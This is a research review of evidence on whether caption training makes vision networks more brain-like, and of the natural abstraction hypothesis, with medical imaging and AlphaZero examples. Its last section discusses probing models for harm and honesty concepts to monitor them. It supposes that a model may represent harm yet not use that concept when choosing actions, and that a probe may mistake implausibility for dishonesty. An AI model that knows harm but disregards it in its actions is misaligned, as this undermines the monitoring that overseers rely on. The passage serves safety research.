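*Better models of human high-level visual cortex emerge from natural language supervision* (Wang, Kay and colleagues, 2023) found that CLIP predicted high-level visual cortex, the regions that respond to things like faces and places, better than an ImageNet classifier did. *Controlled Assessment of CLIP-Style Language-Aligned Vision Models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2023) held the training images constant and found no such benefit. Two later studies found benefits again: *Combined evidence from artificial neural networks and human brain-lesion models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and *High-level visual representations in the human brain* (Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues, 2025).

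| Study | Networks compared | Same training images? | Result in high-level visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CLIP and an ImageNet classifier | No | CLIP better, explaining up to 79% of a voxel's variance |
| Conwell and colleagues | Models trained with and without captions | Yes | No evidence that captions help |
| Chen and colleagues | CLIP, an ImageNet classifier and MoCo (images alone) | No | CLIP adds something in all four fMRI datasets |
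| Chen and colleagues | CLIP's method and SimCLR | Yes, 15 million from Flickr | CLIP adds something in two of the four |
| Doerig and colleagues | Networks that predict caption embeddings or category labels | Yes, 48,000 from COCO | Caption embeddings better |

The 79% is the figure for the best-predicted voxel, not an average. The rows with different training images can't isolate the effect of captions. Wang and colleagues ran controls for this and concluded that language mattered more than the size or diversity of the dataset. But Chen and colleagues point out that CLIP's advantage shrank in those controls and remained mainly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

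Chen and colleagues argue that matching the training images is unfair to CLIP, because its method needs a lot of data. The version trained on Flickr images classified ImageNet pictures with 40.4% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for the original. Their objection is reasonable, but the remedy is to train the image-only networks on as much data as the original CLIP, as they recommend for future work.

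Chen's and Conwell's matched comparisons disagree partly because they measured different things. Chen and colleagues used *partial correlation*. They took CLIP's distances and the brain's, removed from each whatever the rival networks' distances could predict, and correlated what remained. A positive result means that CLIP captures something about the brain that the rival networks miss. It doesn't show that CLIP matches the brain better overall, because those networks may also capture something that CLIP misses.

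Networks trained on labels sometimes predict neural activity better than networks trained on captions. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compares networks of two architectures trained on different datasets. Those trained on ImageNet predicted the activity of neurons better than CLIP did. They also outperformed networks trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, so more data doesn't always help.

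The differences may be small and unstable because brain scores depend mostly on what all networks have in common. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions from networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched fMRI responses were the ones that most networks shared. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of these barely changed its similarity to the brain. Brain scores are therefore poorly suited to detecting the finer distinctions on which labels and captions seem to differ.

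### Captions against labels on the same pictures

Doerig and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of captions and labels as training targets. They trained ten copies of one network to turn a photograph into the embedding of its captions, computed by the language model MPNet. Ten more copies, with the same starting weights, learned to predict which COCO categories the photograph contained. None of the training photographs appeared in the brain data.

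The caption-trained networks matched brain responses better than the category-trained networks under RSA across a wide range of higher visual areas, and the result held for a second architecture. A linear probe could decode the categories about as well from the caption-trained networks as from the category-trained ones, but the category-trained networks had lost much of the information in the caption embeddings. This fits the theory that training a classifier does little to preserve distinctions that are absent from its labels.

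The caption-trained networks also did better than nearly all of 13 well-known models, including CLIP, trained on between one million and hundreds of millions of images. Some of that advantage could have come from training on COCO, since the test pictures were also from COCO. Doerig and colleagues checked this with category-trained networks, which did no better when trained on COCO than when trained on another collection.

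This is consistent with the finding by Conwell and colleagues that captions made no difference. They compared captions with images alone, whereas Doerig and colleagues compared captions with a short list of categories. Captions could easily outperform the list without outperforming good image-only training on the same pictures.

It is also unclear which property of the captions helped. The caption target was a vector of 768 numbers, which is far more detailed than a list of the categories present. MPNet had learned from huge amounts of text, and its developers had further trained it to give similar embeddings to different COCO captions of the same scene. The network trained on MPNet's embeddings therefore learned from much more language than the captions of 48,000 pictures.

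### Whole sentences or a few nouns

Doerig and colleagues tested what in a caption matters by comparing text embeddings with brain responses, without an image network. In high-level cortex, embedding the whole caption gave a better match than embedding only the nouns or only the verbs. It also gave a better match than a list of COCO's category words or the average of separate embeddings for each word in the caption. They conclude that the match depends on the language model's ability to combine information across the caption.

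Word order contributed almost nothing to the brain match. Embeddings of scrambled captions correlated at 0.91 with those of the originals and matched brain responses about as well. Doerig and colleagues suggest that MPNet may recover the original meaning of a simple scrambled caption. It couldn't do that for "a dog chasing a cat", because the same words also describe a cat chasing a dog. So the advantage of whole captions is not evidence that the brain match depends on scene relations.

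Some of the advantage over averaged words could come from how words are weighted. In "A dog chases a cat across a lawn", three of the eight words are "a", so a plain average gives "a" three-eighths of the weight, whereas a model trained on sentences can learn to mostly ignore it.

Other researchers put more emphasis on individual words. Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, describe earlier studies as finding that the match comes mainly from the meanings of the words in the caption. *Language model prediction of visual cortex responses to dynamic social scenes*, which used three-second clips of people's actions, likewise attributes the match in ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, mainly to nouns. In lateral visual cortex, on the side of the brain, language models given descriptions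 of the clips predicted responses better than vision models did.

Lateral cortex may therefore be a better place to look for effects of scene relations. It includes an area that responds to bodies, one of the places where CLIP kept some advantage in Wang and colleagues' controls. But captions of social scenes also name the people and their actions, so a fair test would again need video clips that differ only in the relation.

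Bavaresco and colleagues instead varied the captions for 906 photographs from the Natural Scenes Dataset, comparing one COCO caption per picture with captions from five vision-language models. The table gives the estimated correlation between predicted and measured responses.

| Brain area selective for | COCO captions | Best machine-written captions |
|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Faces | 0.29 | 0.31 |
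| Places | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The best machine-written captions were about 30 words long or more, against 11 for COCO's. The averaged embeddings of all five COCO captions for each picture matched brain responses about as well as the embedding of one of these longer captions. The choice of language model had a more consistent effect. Models with extra training on tasks such as judging whether two texts mean the same thing did better than models that only predict the next word. Embeddings of the same caption can therefore match brain responses well or badly, depending on how the model learned to represent text.

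### Monkeys and stroke patients

A match between language models and visual cortex could mean that language shapes how people see, or that people describe the world using distinctions that any primate's visual system makes. To separate these explanations, Conwell, McMahon and colleagues (2025), in *Monkey See, Model Knew*, showed the same 1,000 photographs to four people and six macaques. They predicted the brain responses with models trained on images alone, models trained on images and captions, and language models given only the captions.

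| Region | Images alone | Images and captions | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, high-level | 0.365 | 0.365 | 0.332 |
| Macaque, high-level | 0.441 | 0.415 | 0.338 |
| Human, early visual | 0.335 | 0.333 | 0.178 |
| Macaque, early visual (one animal) | 0.341 | 0.348 | 0.107 |

Language models predicted high-level cortex in macaques about as well as in people, though macaques have no language. Training on captions made no difference to the scores for people. Language models did much worse in early visual cortex, which responds to details such as edges that captions leave out.

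The gap between image-only models and language models was larger in macaques (0.103) than in people (0.033). This might be a small effect of human language, but the researchers recorded the macaques with electrodes and the people with fMRI, and the macaques had seen far fewer kinds of scene. Conwell and colleagues therefore divided up the variance in the human responses that the best image-only model, the best language model and the macaque data could together explain. The macaque data and at least one model shared 67% of it, the image-only model alone explained 18.4%, and the language model alone explained 14.6%. If language were the main difference between the species, the language model alone should have explained more than the image-only model alone.

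Chen and colleagues found opposing evidence in 33 stroke patients. They scanned water diffusion to measure the condition of the nerve fibres between visual cortex and the left angular gyrus, a region involved in language. In patients with more damage to these fibres, activity in visual cortex resembled CLIP less and the image-only network MoCo more. The fibres' condition correlated with each network's distinctive contribution at 0.41 for CLIP and −0.51 for MoCo. Fibres to the right angular gyrus, which is less specialised for language, showed no such pattern. When Chen and colleagues used the CLIP and SimCLR models trained on the same Flickr images, the correlation for CLIP was still 0.34.

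This is interesting because a difference in training data can't explain why the same network fits some patients better than others. But the evidence is weak. The patients saw only 14 fruits and vegetables, which gives 91 distances per person. Chen and colleagues tested six language regions, and only the left angular gyrus gave a significant result (p = 0.020). They didn't correct for the number of tests, and the simplest correction would raise the p-value to 0.12. A whole-brain analysis identified the same area, but it used the same patients.

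The two studies are compatible if language modestly adjusts a visual system that people largely share with monkeys. A network trained without captions could then match most of high-level visual cortex, and captions would help with only a small remainder.

### What people judge to be similar

Training with captions has a clearer effect on how well models match people's judgements than on how well they predict brain responses. In 2023, Conwell and colleagues compared models trained on the same images and found that captions didn't improve predictions of brain responses. But they found strong evidence that captions helped to predict how people said pictures made them feel. These emotional reactions depend on what a picture means to someone, though they aren't similarity judgements.

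Chen and colleagues directly compared networks with human similarity judgements, using ratings for two sets of objects and odd-one-out choices by 14,025 people for a third. On average, CLIP matched people best, followed by the ImageNet classifier and then MoCo. The pairs that only CLIP placed close together tended to be related in meaning, while MoCo's tended to look alike. These networks were trained on different images, so captions may not explain all of the difference. Still, the results are consistent with the matched comparison of CLIP and DINO on ten million images, in which CLIP grouped things by type and DINO by colour or style.

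Bavaresco and colleagues used data from participants in the Natural Scenes Dataset, who had arranged 100 photographs by similarity. Embeddings of some machine-written captions alone matched these arrangements better than any of six vision networks did, including two trained with CLIP's method. The best combination of captions and language model came close to the lower estimate of the noise ceiling. In the brain data, however, captions and vision networks each explained less than half of the explainable variance in the distances between responses to the photographs.

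When people decide which scenes are similar, they seem to rely mostly on things that a sentence or two can express. They may describe the pictures to themselves as they arrange them. The vision-language models that wrote the captions had also learned from human descriptions which parts of a picture people consider worth mentioning.

Similarity judgements mostly test relations between concepts. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) also covers relational reasoning. The researchers gave three picture-matching tasks to more than 200 trained networks, to macaques, to children and adults in the United States, and to members of the Tsimane, an Indigenous people of Bolivia. The first task was matching by visual and semantic similarity, the second by the regularity of shapes, and the third by relations.

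As the tasks became more abstract, the choices of both networks and monkeys differed more from those of human adults. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) nevertheless showed some shared structure between the networks and every human group. A network can therefore organise pictures somewhat as people do but choose differently when the answer depends on a relation. Language supervision, architecture, size and training method all affected how closely networks matched people.

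### Broader labels and human choices as training data

Labels can also make a network more human-like if they group things as people do. In *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations in convolutional neural networks*, Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021) trained networks with broad labels such as "mammal" and "vehicle", narrower ones such as "dog" and "van", or both. Networks that learned the broad labels first and then the narrower ones best predicted both fMRI responses and similarity judgements. They were also more robust to blur and noise in pictures.

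Training first on broad labels provides the relations between classes that narrow labels leave out. This agrees with the later finding that very coarse labels can produce human-like representations. The two-stage networks also received two labels for each picture, and this extra information may explain some of their advantage over networks trained with one.

How closely a network matches the brain depends on where its labels draw boundaries as well as on how broad they are. *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* studies objects that look like animals, such as a mug shaped like a cow. The front part of people's ventral temporal cortex tends to represent such objects as animals. The researchers further trained one network to classify them as animals and another to classify them as objects. The first network had a correlation of 0.18 with this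 region, compared with 0.11 for the second and 0.08 for a standard ImageNet network. All three correlations are low, but their order shows that relabelling a few ambiguous objects can move a network towards or away from the brain.

The most direct approach is to train on human similarity judgements. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) fitted a "teacher" model to people's odd-one-out choices, used it to generate choices for a much larger set of pictures, and trained existing vision models further on these choices. They then collected new human judgements at several levels of abstraction, from telling apart broad categories to comparing pictures within one category. The retrained models agreed better with people across these levels and also generalised better on other tasks.

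Odd-one-out choices are an unusual kind of relation-rich data because a single choice records a relation between concepts. The teacher model uses a limited number of human choices to predict what people would choose for many new pictures, so any errors in its predictions will spread to the models that learn from it.

### Features that text leaves out

The same question applies to language models, which learn only from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. Some scales, such as pleasantness, had little to do with the senses. Others measured how strongly people experience what a word refers to through sight, touch or smell, or with body parts such as the hands or feet.

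The models agreed with people best on the non-sensory features, less well on the sensory ones and least on those involving movement. This is plausible because people often write about whether something is pleasant but seldom about how their hands move when they peel an orange. Models that had also learned from images agreed better with people, specifically on features related to vision. This is better evidence that the images helped than a general improvement would be, since a model that was simply stronger should have improved on the other features too. But the models with images, such as GPT-4, differed from text-only ones, such as GPT-3.5, in many other ways, and all of these models are now old.

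Adding images to training doesn't always give word representations more sensory content. *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment* (Bavaresco and Fernández, 2025) compared word representations from language-only models with those from models trained contrastively on text paired with images or audio. The language-only models captured more of the experiential features that people report and matched fMRI responses better. A contrastive text encoder learns mostly from short captions, which contain much less about a word like "orange" than books and websites do. Images may therefore help most when they supplement a large amount of running text instead of replacing it.

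## Predicting an AI system's concepts from its training data

How well developers can predict a system's concepts depends on how much the form of the training data affects those concepts. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the form has fairly little effect, because some summaries of the world are much more useful than others and very different learners will find the same ones. If that is right, developers could predict a model's main concepts just by knowing what its data are about, whether the data came as labels, captions or raw images.

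### Claims about the world, people and learners

The hypothesis combines three claims, and some of them could be true while others are false.

For most systems, the information that matters far away is much smaller than a full description. A gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room could use little information about it beyond its temperature, pressure and volume. Collisions amplify tiny uncertainties until nobody can predict where each molecule is, while the total energy stays the same. Likewise, an observer could summarise a gear by its rotation, which they could work out from any small patch of it.

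Another claim is that these summaries are the concepts people already use, such as "temperature", "tree" and "dog". The last is that many kinds of learner, including neural networks, will arrive at the same summaries.

Supporters add that the available abstractions are roughly discrete. In their view, a system may have or lack the concept of a tree, but it won't have a concept that is almost "tree". This would explain how a child can learn a word from a few examples. It would also help people instruct AI systems, because a rough description would be enough to pick out the intended concept.

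Evidence that an abstraction exists in the world is not evidence that networks will learn it. A gas, for example, has a temperature whether or not representing temperature would lower a network's loss.

### When one learner's concepts translate into another's

The most precise result about learners concerns translation. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. These could be the left and right halves of a photograph. The two models make identical predictions about the observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, called *latents*. Each latent Λ has to account for everything the two observations have in common:

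$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

Wentworth and Lorell call this condition *mediation*. For Alice to be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses, her latent must also satisfy *redundancy*, which means that someone could work it out from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. A latent that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*.

To prove this, we start with the case where Alice can work out her latent from either observation. Her latent is then something the observations have in common, and Bob's latent determines it because his accounts for everything they have in common. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, because once X₁ is known, a hidden variable has nothing left to explain. Alice's latent is then a function of Bob's only if she can work it out from X₁. The same goes for X₂.

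Suppose the two halves of a photograph have only the weather in common, and sun and cloud are equally likely. If each half shows the weather unmistakably, the weather is a natural latent. If each half contains a single clue that is right 90% of the time, Bob could use the clue in the left half as a latent. Knowing Bob's latent would then leave 0.47 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about the weather. With nine independent clues in each half, such as shadows and reflections, it would leave at most 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell prove that the theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately, so a concept with many independent traces in the data is a safer prediction than one with few. Similarly, the months kept their circle because many seasonal words carried the same information.

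An online introduction also called *Natural Latents* gives the example of dogs, whose general properties are a natural latent between individual dogs because many dogs share them. This holds if the dogs are chosen at random. Two dogs from one litter also share a breed, so "dog" no longer accounts for everything they have in common. Which concept is natural therefore depends on which observations the learner compares.

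The theorem covers only learners that agree in their predictions about the observations, whereas an image classifier predicts a label and not the rest of the picture. Some sets of observations also have no natural latent. Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can compute it. A network could contain a concept in a form that no practical probe can read, just as an encrypted message contains the same information as the original but can't be read without the key.

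Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is largely the default in practice. They cite as evidence how quickly babies learn words and the work by Huh and colleagues on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. The second is now weaker evidence, because later tests found that models agree mostly about broad groups.

### The case against natural abstractions

Critics of the hypothesis argue that learners share concepts mainly because the learners themselves are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". A system with unlimited memory could store every case separately and wouldn't need summaries. Goals matter too. In a game on a grid of 36 black or white squares, one player might earn points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half, while another earns points for black squares in the middle and white squares around the edge. Even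 with the same view and memory, the players would probably learn to divide the grid differently.

Supporters accept that a system's goals and senses affect which abstractions it uses, but they think the world determines which ones are available. They add that if both players shared a board, each would have to predict the other's moves and would need both ways of dividing the grid. A very capable, general system would be in that position with nearly everything.

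They add that people can understand the dance honeybees use to tell each other where food is, although people have no need for it. Critics reply that this isn't convergence by default, because it took years of study by people who set out to understand bees.

Park's map experiments are close to a real version of the grid game. Critics can cite the differences in how single-task networks arranged the same cities, while supporters can cite how similar the networks became when trained on more tasks.

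Another objection is that whether information is redundant depends on the variables used to describe the system. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the two positions, either one reveals the side, so the side is redundant. If the variables are the midpoint and the distance between the particles, only the midpoint reveals the side, so it isn't redundant. Physicists use both descriptions. Supporters answer that the physical world favours variables that each describe a small region of space. This reply is fairly convincing for photographs, but weaker for medical records and web pages, which have no equally obvious way to be divided.

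A supporter of the hypothesis should be troubled by capable learners that have long experience of the same things but don't share a concept, like a programmer who used a laptop every day for years without forming the idea of a laptop. A smooth range of slightly different concepts would also count against the hypothesis, because it predicts a few distinct ones. A critic would want to see an abstraction that persists when a system's senses, goals and memory change. Number and distance are plausible candidates.

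Many results don't settle whether the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, because it is about "a wide variety" of learners, and a supporter can treat any single mismatch as an exception. Few people are working to make it more precise; Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. A developer needs a narrower prediction anyway, of whether a particular network will learn a particular distinction from a particular dataset.

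### Five questions about a dataset

The theory and experiments suggest five questions for predicting whether a network will keep a distinction, such as the difference between a dog chasing a cat and a cat chasing a dog.

| Question | Why it matters | For the chase |
|---|---|---|
| Does the distinction vary independently of others? | If it doesn't, the network can learn a substitute | If dogs always do the chasing, "dog" can stand in for "chaser" |
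| Do the labels or text record it? | Training on labels or captions does little to preserve what they omit | Labels and tags don't, and captions sometimes do |
| Does lowering the loss require it? | A network can ignore information that is in the data | CLIP's loss hardly ever requires it |
| How often does it appear? | Language models represent frequent relations more simply | Chases are rare in captions |
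| How many tasks depend on it? | More tasks tend to bring it out more clearly | Matching captions is only one task |

When predicting a system's concepts, the loss seems to deserve more weight than the text, because CLIP learns little even from the relations its captions state. There is no universal frequency threshold, since the number of co-occurrences needed varied between language models.

The questions are better for predicting what a probe could read than for predicting which things a network will place close together. They also require the developer to have thought of the distinction in advance.

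### A kidney stone in codes and in reports

Medical scans are a useful test because hospitals store two descriptions of the same patient. Take a computed tomography (CT) scan, a three-dimensional X-ray image, of someone with a small stone in the left kidney, high blood pressure and a harmless cyst in the liver. The hospital assigns *diagnosis codes* to the patient's stay, mainly for records and billing. A radiologist writes a report describing the scan. The questions give these predictions for one network trained on the codes and another trained to match scans with reports:

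| Distinction | In the codes? | In the report? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney stone or none | Yes | Yes | Both networks keep it |
| Left or right kidney | No | Yes | Only the report network might keep it, if its loss requires the side |
| High blood pressure or normal | Yes | Rarely | The code network keeps any visible signs that go with it |
| Liver cyst or none | Rarely | Yes | The report network keeps it better |

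The closest published comparison is *Merlin*, by Blankemeier, Kumar and colleagues (2024). They trained a model on 15,331 abdominal CT scans to predict about 1.8 million diagnosis codes and, as in CLIP, to match scans with radiologists' reports. They then tested whether it could recognise 30 findings from short written descriptions without further training. The F1 score combines the share of flagged scans that have the finding with the share of scans with the finding that are flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

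| Training | F1 |
|---|---|
| Codes and reports, with reports split by organ | 0.741 |
| Reports only, split by organ | 0.730 |
| Codes and whole reports | 0.656 |

Leaving out the codes lowered the score by only 0.011, and the 95% intervals for the two versions overlap. This fits the prediction that reports are enough for learning the findings that radiologists write down. It is weaker evidence about what a network learns from codes alone, because such a network never learns to match scans with text and so can't be tested this way.

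Splitting the reports mattered much more than adding the codes, although it added no information. A model can match a whole report to its scan using a few striking findings, so it seldom needs the others to reduce its loss. When it has to match the liver section alone, the state of the liver matters every time. Blankemeier and colleagues give a simpler explanation, that short sections look more like the descriptions used in the test. Both could be right. Splitting slightly reduced the model's accuracy at matching scans with whole reports, which fits their explanation.

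The prediction about blood pressure was less successful. Blankemeier and colleagues trained the models further to predict which patients would develop one of six chronic diseases within five years, including high blood pressure and diabetes. Codes should have been most useful here, but the model trained on reports alone had an AUC of 0.758, and the model trained on reports and codes had an AUC of 0.757 (guessing gives 0.5). The reports-only model may have learned the visible signs of these diseases before the further training or during it. A linear probe would be a better test. Testing the prediction about the left and right kidneys would require scans that differ only in the side.

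### When labels beat descriptions

Training on written reports looks less effective in work on chest CT. *GreenRFM* (2026) compares training on diagnosis labels with training on descriptions of what findings look like, such as their density, shape and distribution. The descriptions gave an AUC of 0.835, even with the diagnostic category added, compared with 0.848 for the labels. The test measured diagnosis, which is what the labels record, so it favored training on labels. Testing on COCO's own categories similarly favored networks trained on COCO's labels.

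Labels can also help a model learn more from reports. *Learning Anatomy-Grounded CT Vision-Language Representations with Organ-Hierarchical Report Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that scored 76.8 out of 100 after learning only to match scans with reports. Training it first to recognise disease concepts raised the score to 80.7. Using a hierarchy of organs to decide how closely scans and reports should match raised it to 84.9. The hierarchy came from the reports, so the last improvement can't be due to new facts about the patients.

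Reports need this kind of help because they are so repetitive. According to *Clinical Reports Are Not Image Captions* (2026), 59% of the validation sentences in CT-RATE, a chest CT collection, appear word for word in at least 50 training reports. Suppose 16 of the 32 scans in a batch have the text "The liver is normal". Even a perfect model can't determine which of these identical sentences belongs to which scan, so its loss on each of the 16 can't fall below log 16, or about 2.8 nats. The loss also counts a scan of one patient's healthy liver as a mismatch with the same sentence from another patient's report.

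To avoid relying on the original wording, the researchers had a language model rewrite each sentence as a finding, its location and whether the finding was present, absent or uncertain. They trained only a small linear layer on top of two frozen encoders, one for scans and one for text. This gave the best results on three collections, ahead of models whose entire encoders had been trained.

The scan encoder had learned from 266,000 CT scans without any reports. A linear layer was enough to connect its representations to the findings, so the encoder must already have kept much of the relevant information. The reports mainly supplied names for it. Predictions based on what the text mentions will therefore underestimate what a network learns from the images alone.

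A system's poor answers can also understate what its image encoder has learned. *Decompose and Describe* (2026) compares ways of training a language model to write reports from the same frozen scan encoder. Training the model only to write the report gave an F1 score of 15.9% on CT-RATE, and breaking the task into separate diagnoses raised this to 39.0%. On abdominal scans from the Merlin collection, the score rose from 16.6% to 23.2%. Since the encoder did not change, the language model missed findings at least partly because it failed to use information the encoder already provided.

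### Chess concepts that people didn't have

Training on radiologists' reports steers a network towards concepts people already use. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's chess program, learned by playing against itself, without human games. Earlier work had still found familiar human chess concepts in its network, which is some of the better evidence for natural abstractions. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that people lack.

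They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's representations and searched for the sparsest direction that met a set of constraints:

$$\min \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad \text{such that the constraints for the concept hold}$$

Minimising the sum of absolute values, ‖v‖₁, favours directions that use few units. The constraints could describe a single position or a sequence of moves, so the method could find the idea behind a plan. Schut and colleagues then kept only the concepts that passed two tests. Another AI system had to be able to learn the concept and use it to choose better moves, and the concept had to contain information that was present in the network's representations of AlphaZero's games but missing from its representations of human games.

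Four leading grandmasters studied example positions for the remaining concepts and then chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. In one example, most players would use a rook to capture a pawn near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board. Schut and colleagues found that the new concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break the usual principles of chess. They suggest that people form habits early about which ideas belong in which positions, and that AlphaZero had no such habits.

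This counts against the claim that a network's useful concepts will be the ones people already have, even in a game that experts have studied for centuries. It gives limited support to the weaker claim that people can learn a network's concepts once they see examples, because the filter removed any concept that another AI system couldn't learn, and people would probably find those hardest. Four players are also too few to estimate the size of the effect. A concept that is missing from human games might also be one that grandmasters know but rarely play.

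Knowing what the training data record doesn't always help to predict a system's concepts. It couldn't have helped with AlphaZero, whose games had no captions or commentary. The loss is a better clue, because it rewarded whatever helped AlphaZero win, and winning at chess evidently requires some concepts that people use and some that they had overlooked.

### Same data, different internals

Data can't fully determine a network's concepts, because different internal structures can produce the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell trace this point to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. Even in the simple networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the starting weights affected how a network organised the same items.

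Separately trained language models have much in common. The Pythia models developed induction heads at about the same point in training, and models that differ only in their random seed have largely the same nearest neighbours. But these models had the same architecture and training text, so the results show that chance matters little when everything else is fixed. They are weak evidence about models from different companies with different data. Predictions from data should therefore be more reliable for a new version of an existing model than for a new kind of system.

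### Looking for harm or honesty inside a model

Safety researchers would like to find concepts such as harm and honesty inside a model so that they can monitor those concepts or use them to state the model's goals. Supporters of natural abstractions are more confident about the things people care about, such as other people or freedom, than about human values as a whole, which vary between cultures. Critics add that a concept like justice depends on human instincts and history in a way that "tree" doesn't.

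Unlike AlphaZero, language models are trained to predict what people write, and people often write about what is harmful, fair or dishonest. Even if justice isn't a natural concept for every possible learner, a model has to represent how people use the word "justice" if it is to predict their sentences well. Judging by the five questions, a model is therefore likely to learn a concept of "what people would call harmful", but it may not use that concept when it chooses its own actions.

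Honesty is a harder case because the same sentence can be a lie or a sincere mistake, and text seldom shows whether the writer believed it. If the lies in a probe's training examples are all obvious falsehoods, such as "Paris is in Japan", the probe may learn to detect implausible statements instead of dishonest ones. The two properties always occur together in those examples, as in the case where dogs always do the chasing. A fair test would need to include honest mistakes, believable lies and statements that are true but misleading.

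Another check, based on redundancy, is to fit a probe for harm on one kind of text, such as court judgments, and test it on a very different kind, such as messages between friends. If the probe fails on the messages, researchers may have found a concept that applies only to legal writing, even though people use the same word for harm in both kinds of text.
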